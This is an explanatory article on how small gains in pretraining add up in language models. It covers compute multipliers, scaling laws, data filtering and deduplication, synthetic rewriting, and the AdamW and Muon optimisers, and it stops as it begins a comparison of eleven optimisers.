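# How small training improvements add up in frontier AI models: data cleaning, optimisers and architecture

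## What does it mean for a training change to be worth "1.2 times the compute"?

A new large language model from a leading developer usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once. The developer has cleaned the training data, retuned the training procedure, changed the neural network's internal design and, often, used more computing power. Most of these changes are small, and they are hard to compare because a better filter for web pages has little in common with a new kind of network layer. Developers therefore measure them all in compute, the amount of arithmetic a training run uses. A change is "worth 1.2 times the compute" if, with no extra arithmetic, it produces a model as good as the old method would have produced with 20 per cent more.

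### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens. The network is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters, then changes them so that the token that actually comes next in the text becomes a little more probable.

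Researchers measure a model's success by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and a loss of 4.2 corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 1 in 67. Researchers calculate the loss on text kept out of training (Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens) and call it the validation loss or test loss.

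Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. In the usual estimate, from Kaplan and colleagues, passing one token through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

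All of this describes pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the text in a large corpus. This produces a "base" model that continues text. Post-training then makes the base model answer questions, use tools and carry out tasks. According to the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025), post-training usually combines further training on demonstrations, further training on preferences or other feedback, and reinforcement learning (trial and error) where a reward exists.

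### What goes into a recipe

Everything that fixes a training run apart from its compute budget makes up the training recipe. The choices in it fall into three groups:

- Data: which text to collect, what to filter out or deduplicate, and in what proportions to mix the rest.
- Optimiser and settings: the update rule, the size of each update (the learning rate) and its schedule over the run, and the amount of text per update (the batch size). Settings of this kind, which developers choose before training, are hyperparameters.
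- Architecture: how the layers compute and connect, how the network represents the position of a token, whether every parameter takes part in processing every token.

Raffel divides the field differently. He puts optimisers and architecture in one camp and adds separate camps for post-training, engineering and those who work only on the model's input. He thinks many frontier developers run semi-isolated teams along these lines, but he doubts that the work divides so neatly. For instance, some optimisers might work better with noisy data, and some architectures might suit a mixed corpus, in which case the value of one choice depends on another.

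### Scaling laws

Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. Over a wide range, one formula describes the fall well:

loss = L0 + A × C^(−a)

C is training compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains because even a perfect predictor can't fully predict text. Researchers fit the constants A and a to a series of training runs, where A sets the height of the curve and a sets how fast it falls.

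*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fits the formula to small Transformers, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models. With L0 set at 1.9, it finds A = 86.2 and a = 0.093. The formula then gives a loss of 4.16 at 10^17 FLOP and 3.73 at 10^18 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 per cent of the loss above the L0 floor. Halving that remainder takes about 1,700 times the compute, which is why developers care about savings in compute.

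If you subtract the floor and put both axes on a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −a. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, cautions that the law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different experimental set-ups give different slopes.

The same compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. In one of their methods, they fixed compute at each of nine levels and varied the number of parameters. At each level, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. Smaller models could not predict well however much text they saw, and larger ones used up the budget before they saw enough text. As compute grew, the best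 number of parameters and the best number of tokens rose in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (AdamW in place of Adam), a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of the same data sources, which may explain some of the gap.

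The Chinchilla ratio is a model's tokens per parameter divided by that optimal 20. Many developers now train far above a ratio of 1. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts the open model OLMo-7B at 17.5 and Meta's Llama 3 70B at over 10. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, a ratio of about 95. The figure of 20 minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a case in which users will draw 10 trillion tokens from a model as good as a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style one. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data instead cuts the total compute for training and use by 28 per cent.

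### The compute multiplier

If a developer improves the training recipe and trains a new series of models, the new curve of loss against compute lies below the old one. The vertical gap between the curves is a difference in loss, which is hard to interpret because it isn't obvious whether 0.04, say, is a lot. The horizontal gap is easier to use because it compares the compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss. The compute multiplier is the old recipe's compute divided by the new recipe's. If the old recipe needs compute C to reach a given loss and the new one needs C/1.2, the multiplier is 1.2.

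Many papers call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to measure the value of improvements made after pretraining. They look for a smaller model that, with the improvement, outperforms a larger model without it, and measure the gain by the difference in training compute between the two.

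The standard way to test a change to pretraining is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component or put back its older version, train again, and measure how much worse the result is. Gundlach and colleagues did this for activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and recorded the compute needed to reach a fixed validation loss in each case.

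On their fitted curve, a multiplier of 1.2 at 10^17 FLOP lowers the loss from 4.16 to 4.12, a change of less than 1 per cent. A multiplier of 2 lowers it to 4.02. So a gain that would save a developer a sixth of its training bill barely changes the loss, which is what the experiment measures.

Loss also can't neutrally compare models trained on different data, because it measures how predictable a particular body of text is. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared corpora as well as model designs, so they plotted scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks against compute. For each candidate, they found the least compute at which its curve reached the reference score, then took the ratio between that and the reference model's compute. This works, but benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and Patel and Han expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have produced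 very different multipliers.

A training run's effective compute is its actual compute times the multiplier of its recipe, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains in an essay on software progress. A developer who doubles the FLOP and also adopts a recipe worth 1.2 times the compute has 2.4 times the effective compute of the earlier run. The multiplier only has meaning relative to a named older recipe.

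### When the curves are not parallel

A single multiplier describes a change fully only if the saving is the same at every scale. In the formula, that means the new recipe at compute C does as well as the old one at 1.2 × C:

L0 + A × (1.2 × C)^(−a) = L0 + (A × 1.2^(−a)) × C^(−a)

Only the constant in front has changed, not the floor or the exponent, so the two lines are parallel on logarithmic axes once the floor is subtracted. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a new attention mechanism, cites recent studies in which most modelling and optimisation techniques do not change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found that four changes together made little difference to the exponent, which was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.089 for one with older choices restored.

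They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before it and that processes text one token after another. The LSTM's exponent was different, at 0.067, so the lines spread apart and the multiplier depends on the loss at which it is measured. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The two fitted exponents imply that the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

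Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and treat any single multiplier as the value of that function at one point. If the old recipe's loss levels off above the target, no amount of compute can reach the target and the multiplier is undefined. A figure of "1.2 times" is therefore incomplete without the older recipe, the performance measure and the scale.

### Two ways to spend a gain

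Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly discovers many compute multipliers. He said companies frequently find small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium-sized ones of about 2, and every once in a while very large ones of about 10. If the gains multiplied together, which is not guaranteed, four small ones would roughly equal a medium-sized one and thirteen would roughly equal a very large one.

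Amodei illustrates the idea with a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks. After a change worth a factor of 2, the same 40 per cent costs $5 million. That is one way to spend the gain. The other is to keep the budget at $10 million and get a better model. Amodei's example has scores rising by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, so a straight line between his points gives the following, where all figures beyond the $5 million are arithmetic on his numbers:

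| Compute multiplier | Cost of a 40% score | Score for $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (old recipe) | $10 million | 40% |
| 1.2 | $8.3 million | about 42% |
| 2 | $5 million | about 46% |
| 10 | $1 million | 60% |

In practice, according to Amodei, companies put the entire saving into training smarter models and tend to raise their budgets as well, because a more capable model is worth so much. Efficiency gains at the frontier therefore rarely reduce spending on training.

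Amodei bases the round numbers for his classes on experience, without naming the changes or saying how anyone measured them, and he can have direct knowledge of only one company's current recipes. His multiplier is also broader than the one in the research papers. He counts in dollars and includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, and he notes that new generations of hardware have the same effect. A FLOP count misses these gains. For example, FlashAttention, a faster way of performing one of the Transformer's main computations, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so it would have a multiplier in Amodei's sense but none in an ablation like Gundlach and colleagues'.

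### Why the measurements are mostly about pretraining

Pretraining is unusually convenient to study because it has a smooth measure of success that applies to both tiny and huge models, and researchers can fit a curve using small runs. The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight graphics processors. Historical studies also tend to focus on pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 200 evaluations of published models, all on two text-prediction benchmarks.

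Post-training has no equivalent measure. Teaching a model to follow instructions changes what it is useful for but does not make pretraining more efficient, so the change does not appear in a curve of pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning raises scores on mathematics and coding tests, but calculating a compute multiplier requires knowing how much compute was used, and Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

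The gap matters because much recent progress falls within it. According to Amodei, companies mainly scaled pretraining until 2023, and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning became a second focus in 2024. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, though their own experiment covers only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models is worth about 10 times the pretraining compute, although reasoning models use much more compute for each answer.

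## How much does better training data contribute?

A training run uses the same compute on every token, whether the token comes from a physics textbook or a cookie notice. Better data saves compute by reducing how much goes to text that teaches the model little. In small controlled experiments, improving the data has saved more compute than improving the model, but the gap is probably narrower in the largest runs.

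Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers who build a new dataset often train a new kind of model on it too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *DataComp-LM* by having every participant use the same architecture, training code and hyperparameters at each of five scales and change only the text. The scales run from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens (2 × 10^19 FLOP) to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens (1.1 × 10^22 FLOP). They also released a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tests and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

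### From web crawl to training set

Software first has to separate the text of each page from its HTML code, menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies extracted text files, which many older datasets used, but stricter extraction programs give better results. Li and colleagues measured CORE scores for 1.4-billion-parameter models of 20.7 with Common Crawl's files, and 24.1 and 24.5 with two stricter extractors. They chose the extractor that scored 24.1 because it runs eight times as fast as the other.

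Simple rules then remove whole documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied some of these rules one at a time to a random sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English left 28.2 per cent of the tokens, a rule against repeated lines and phrases left 45.3 per cent, and a rule requiring at least two common words such as "the" or "of" left 50.4 per cent. The full set of rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, left 13 per cent. Removing spam and word lists saves compute for almost any developer, while the English filter does so only for those who want an English-language model.

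The next step is to remove copies, so that the model doesn't use compute to memorise the same page. Copies become more common as a crawl grows. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-duplicates made up 33 per cent of one filtered dataset and 83 per cent of another built in the same way from 20 times as many crawl files. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens. The model trained on a sample that preserved the duplicates scored 34.1 on CORE, and the one trained on a sample of the deduplicated text scored 41.7. A random sample of the text before deduplication did better still, at 44.4. It contained few duplicates, but it was more likely to include pages that many sites had copied, which tend to be good.

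The most important step in DataComp-LM was filtering documents with a quality classifier. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a simple and very fast program that looks at words and pairs of words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of what they wanted (answers to instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"), and half were ordinary web pages. They then scored every document in the pool with the classifier and kept the top 10 per cent. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, this raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2, more than any of six alternatives, including asking a language model whether each document was helpful. The choice of examples made a large difference. At 6.9 billion parameters, the score was 41.0 with the instruction-style examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles. Mohri and colleagues calculate that 2.1 per cent of the original tokens survive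 all the steps up to this point.

Developers also set mixture weights, the share of training tokens that comes from each source. A common recipe takes two-thirds from the web and one-third from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites. Li and colleagues found that adding that third to C4, an older and loosely filtered web dataset, raised CORE from 23.7 to 25.9, but adding it to their own classifier-filtered text lowered CORE from 31.1 to 29.5. The extra sources were better than average web text but apparently worse, for these tests, than the best web text. A developer who wants a model that writes code would still include code, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weak at code and mathematics.

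Some developers then have a language model rewrite documents, which adds tokens, whereas the earlier steps remove them. Many also save their best text for the end of the run. In their largest run, Li and colleagues switched for the last few hundred billion tokens to a mix of 70 per cent web text, filtered more strictly than before, and 30 per cent mathematics. They did not test how much the switch helped. Fang and colleagues tested this approach on general web text with 7-billion-parameter models. Using better data in the last 10 per cent of training gave a CORE score of 41.0, against 41.3 when the same data was mixed in throughout. When the better data was used in the last 20 per cent, both approaches scored 41.6. Fang and colleagues suggest that the order may matter more for small amounts of special material.

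### What the whole pipeline saved

The final DataComp-LM model, with 6.9 billion parameters and about 2.6 trillion training tokens, scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 per cent with 6.6 times the compute. This was a striking result for open data in 2024, but the dataset's compute multiplier is not 6.6. Meta trained Llama 3 8B at a Chinchilla ratio of about 95, against about 19 for the DataComp-LM model, so it was much further into the range where extra tokens improve a model little. The models also differ in ways other than their data.

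*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a cleaner estimate, from more than 500 models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP. The paper introduces a different filter, which ranks web documents by their similarity to example benchmark questions and keeps the top 10 per cent. On web text already filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, using this filter was equivalent to training with 4.7 times the compute and no further filtering, or 1.8 times the compute and the DataComp-LM classifier. Dividing 4.7 by 1.8 implies that the classifier itself was worth about 2.6 times the compute. That is a large gain by the standards of Amodei's classes, even though the classifier does not need to understand the text.

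The figure of 4.7 is an average over ten benchmarks, and the gain varied widely among them. On a second pool of web text, where the average was also 4.7, the same filter was equivalent to using 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 5.2 times on MMLU and only 1.8 times on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. A filter can find the particular documents that contain science facts, whereas a model can learn how pronouns are used from almost any text. Selecting data to suit some tests can also lead to lower scores on others. A 7-billion-parameter model whose data was matched to the ten benchmarks scored 44.2 on 39 other tests, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on the DataComp-LM dataset.

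### Why loss cannot compare corpora

These studies had to rely on benchmarks because loss depends on how predictable the text is. A model trained and tested on children's stories will probably have a lower loss than one trained and tested on legal opinions, even if the second model has learned far more.

Testing both models on the same text removes this problem but favours the corpus that most resembles that text. Mohri and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the loss on three quite different collections: general web pages, educational pages and synthetic text. They also cite 2025 work by Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on text that people regard as high quality. Whether one dataset is better than another can therefore depend on which reasonable measure is used.

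### Corpora against model recipes, 2019 to 2025

James Betker of OpenAI wrote in a 2023 blog post, quoted by Willison (2024), that nearly all of the many generative models he had trained ended up behaving the same way when given the same dataset and enough training. In his view, the dataset determines how a model behaves, while the architecture and optimiser only determine how efficiently it gets there. His remark was informal and included no figures. It also concerns the end point of training, whereas a compute multiplier measures how much compute is needed to reach a given point.

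Patel and Han measured this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They differ in optimiser, learning-rate schedule and layer design. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

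They trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus, including all 49 pairs at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. To draw scaling curves, they used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with at least three runs at each point. At each budget, they looked for the best split between model size and tokens. All runs used the same tokeniser, context length and batch size. Most of the questions in their ten benchmarks were multiple-choice.

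At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Over six years, that averages 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 times a year for the model recipe. The gain from upgrading both was smaller than the product of the two separate gains.

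The benchmark probably favours data improvements. Most of the successful corpora are filtered English web prose, and the test questions are written in a similar style. The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources that include patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such material helps little with the ten tests, and they expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it is bigger. The tests are also noisy. GPT-NeoX, one of the model recipes, scored below the older GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP even though it had a lower loss on held-out educational text.

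The error bars on the model-side figure understate its uncertainty, as Patel and Han point out. They tuned only one important hyperparameter, the peak learning rate. They did this at five combinations of model size and data, then used a fitted formula for the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published suitable settings for small models. A recipe with badly chosen settings looks less efficient than it is, so poor tuning could move the 3.7 in either direction.

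The experiment's small scale is a bigger problem. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining at the frontier, 50 million times the largest budget in this experiment. Patel and Han think that much of the value of model research lies in making such runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. This benefit doesn't show up in small runs that were never going to fail. The experiment also included no synthetic text and few new sources, since most of its corpora are different selections from Common Crawl. The result is good evidence that data mattered more than model design for small models on easy tests, but it can't establish the same ratio at the frontier.

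### Filtering against repetition

Patel and Han also give the main reason to think the data figure would shrink for larger models. Strict selection helps a small model because it has little capacity and sees few tokens, but a large model has room for mediocre text and needs far more text overall. The filtered DataComp-LM dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 1 trillion without near-duplicates. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. Training that long on the filtered dataset would take about four passes through it, and about 15 passes through the distinct documents.

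Repeating training data does less damage if the developer adjusts the training settings. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over the DataComp-LM dataset with one pass over the RefinedWeb text it came from, which is ten times larger. With standard settings, repetition lowered the score of a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens from 0.550 with one pass to 0.489 with ten. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, which beat the single pass over the larger dataset. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, and a few passes over the less strictly filtered text would then probably score higher.

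In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. Under standard settings, more passes or more parameters eventually made the loss worse. With weight decay about 30 times the usual value, larger models kept improving. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. By their estimate, the two methods together could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data, and the best set of models they actually trained matched it with 3.75 times less. Unlike a compute multiplier, these methods use more compute to reduce the amount of text needed.

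The effect of repetition also depends on model size, so small experiments are easy to misread. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. As the model grows, the best number of repeats falls if the amount of training data stays fixed, but rises if the data grows too. Whether a larger model tolerates less repetition therefore depends on how much other text the developer can add.

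A developer can also loosen its quality filter instead of repeating data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared the top 1 per cent of documents by quality with the next 9 per cent. After 30 billion tokens, the top 1 per cent had been repeated so often that the model using it had a loss of 2.80, against 2.33 for the model using the next 9 per cent.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, tried to find the best balance in general. They sorted web text into quality bands, trained models on different mixtures and fitted a formula in which each repeat of a document adds less than the one before. The formula came from models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the loss of larger ones, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 per cent. They then used it to search for the best mixture from a pool of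 500 billion tokens. The last column is arithmetic on their figures:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from top 5% | Share from next 15% | Share from next 20% | Passes over top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,000 billion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1,000 billion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

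Larger models and longer runs need more varied data, consistent with the objection, but the mixtures remain very selective. Even in the last row, the model would train on the best text about 16 times and on almost nothing from the bottom 60 per cent of the pool. These are mostly predictions, but Liu and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on its predicted best mixture, and that mixture beat the alternatives they tried.

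Researchers agree less on whether the best filtering strictness changes steadily with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that it does, even when no text is repeated. The best share to keep was 3 per cent at 10^20 FLOP and 30 per cent at 10^23, and on a fitted curve it rises by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. The best share shifted much more slowly when the model size stayed fixed and only the number of tokens grew, which is closer to how developers train small models for heavy use. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran a similar test with a standard quality classifier and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. It attributes the difference to extrapolation, which seems partly justified because the runs behind the fitted curve stopped at 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

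Mohri and colleagues make the most radical claim, that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, continuing each run for as long as it helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the raw text than on almost all the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw text. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents whose words had been shuffled. One possible explanation is that a large model can handle good and bad text in separate parts of the network, while in a small one the two interfere.

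Mohri and colleagues estimate, however, that the raw text would overtake the filtered text only at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the frontier. They repeated the comparison on larger samples, with RefinedWeb's rules as the only filter, and extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens. They say filtering should still matter when compute is the bottleneck, which it is for frontier developers today.

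The objection is therefore right that filtering helps less as scale grows, but filtering still has value at the sizes tested so far. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 6,000 times the largest compute budget in Patel and Han, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 on the ten benchmarks with the DataComp-LM classifier and 63.3 without it. Very strict selection probably loses its value first, and basic junk removal last. Because data filtering is scale-dependent, a multiplier of 12.0 from small models probably overstates what the same filters would save at the frontier.

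### Rewriting scarce text

A developer who has run short of good text can also have a language model write more of it. The usual method is to rephrase existing documents, for example as a lesson or as questions and answers, so that the new model can train on the same facts several times in different words. Nemotron-CC is a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rephrased text. A language model rewrote the worst documents once and the best ones in five different styles.

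The largest reported savings come from *BeyondWeb* (2025), which trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens. Training on its rewritten data was 7.7 times as fast as training on RedPajama, an older web-based dataset, and 2.7 times as fast as training on the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. The second figure is more informative because RedPajama is a weak baseline by current standards. The company behind the paper curates data for other developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

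*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that the rewriting instructions had the most effect, and that structured teaching formats did better than simple paraphrase. The average test score rose from 13.8 without synthetic text to 16.8 when synthetic text made up 60 to 80 per cent of the mix. The mix still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language. For most kinds of rewriting, increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters added almost nothing. This is some evidence that the gain comes more from the new format than from distillation, in which a stronger model passes on its own knowledge.

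Rewriting also uses compute, and a fair multiplier has to include it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the full compute use of a method that trains its own generator. Training and running the generator took 26.7 per cent of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. At the larger size, counting the generator would reduce a twofold saving in pretraining compute to about 1.6-fold. The method still gave clear gains over repeating the original text, and the advantage remained after instruction fine-tuning. But these models are tiny, and no comparable public accounts exist for the runs where frontier developers most need extra text.

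## How much do optimisers and their settings contribute?

The optimiser affects how much a model learns from each batch of training text. For about a decade, most developers of large models used Adam or its successor AdamW, according to *On MUON optimization* (2026). Researchers have since proposed many replacements, often claiming that these optimisers need only half as many training tokens. In careful comparisons, the best ones save about 10 to 30 per cent. Many of the original claims came from comparisons with an AdamW run that had a badly chosen learning rate, which can waste more tokens than the best replacements save.

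### AdamW

After each batch of text, the training software calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The simplest optimiser moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its gradient. But gradients differ greatly in size, so a step size that is safe for the parameter with the largest gradient barely moves most of the others.

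AdamW rescales the step for each parameter separately. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write out the rule. For a single parameter w with gradient g, and without a small correction for the first steps, it is:

m ← β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g

v ← β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

The first line computes a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum, and the second does the same for their squares. The constants β1 and β2, both a little below 1, control how much weight the averages give to older gradients. The learning rate η sets the step size, λ sets the strength of weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

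Suppose one parameter's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's stays at 1. In both cases m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so m/√v is 1 and both parameters move by η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while √v doesn't, and the parameter hardly moves. AdamW therefore takes full steps where the gradients are consistent from batch to batch and small steps where they are mostly noise.

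### Muon

Most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices, tables of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. AdamW ignores this and treats every entry on its own. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix, M, and in its ideal form splits it into three factors:

M = P S Qᵀ

The columns of Q are directions in the layer's input, the columns of P are the matching directions in its output, and S is a diagonal matrix of "singular values" that gives the strength of each pair. Muon replaces M with P Qᵀ, which has the same directions but gives all of them a strength of 1. The update, including weight decay, is then:

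W ← (1 − η × λ) × W − η × P Qᵀ

For example, if M has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), it is already diagonal, so P and Q are both the identity matrix and the singular values are 3 and 1. A step proportional to M would change the weights three times as much in the first direction as in the second. Muon uses the identity matrix instead of M, so it changes the weights equally in both directions.

AdamW would do much the same here, because each direction corresponds to a separate entry. The two optimisers differ if M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are still 3 and 1, but they now belong to the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Muon again produces rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives both directions an equal step. With steady gradients, AdamW turns every entry into 1, so its update changes the weights only along (1, 1) and loses the weaker direction, (1, −1). Some researchers think Muon's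 gains come from updating weak directions like this one, which may carry what the model learns from rare examples.

Computing the three factors exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates P Qᵀ with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales M down to get a starting matrix X and then repeats:

X ← a × X + b × (X Xᵀ) X + c × (X Xᵀ)² X

The usual constants are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, and five rounds are typical. In the example, the scaled singular values start at 0.95 and 0.32, and one round brings them to 0.75 and 0.94. These constants quickly bring the values close to 1, but the values never settle there exactly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses ten rounds for its V4 models. The last two use different constants (2, −1.5 and 0.5) to hold the values at 1, according to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026).

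The approximation may get worse as models grow. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked the singular values in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers the values shrank slowly as model size increased, but in some late layers they shrank almost as fast as the models grew. At frontier scale, the usual five rounds would no longer bring such small values near 1, so developers would need more rounds or better constants.

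Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW usually updates the rest, including the table that converts tokens into numbers. SOAP, another matrix-based optimiser, finds the main directions of the gradient and applies an Adam-like rule along them. SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less because it keeps one running average instead of two.

### Learning rate, weight decay, batch size and schedule

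If the learning rate is too low, the model is still far from its best when it has trained on all its tokens. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss rises or becomes unstable.

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting, so developers have to tune the two together. With a learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by 0.08 per cent. The overall size of a weight matrix has little effect on a modern network's output, because the layers rescale the numbers that pass between them. But size does affect training, because an update of fixed length changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one. Weight decay stops the weights from growing so large that updates barely change their direction.

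A larger batch size gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates for the same number of tokens. Developers of large models want large batches because they can split each one across many chips. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets twice the learning rate. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more text to each batch no longer reduces the noise enough to make up for the lost updates.

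Developers also change the learning rate during the run. It usually rises from zero over a short warm-up and later falls to a small fraction of its peak, either gradually along a cosine curve or after a long constant stretch.

### Eleven optimisers, each tuned separately

Papers on new optimisers had mostly reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) suspected that AdamW had not been tuned properly in many of these papers. Their benchmark, first released in September 2025 and since revised, compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

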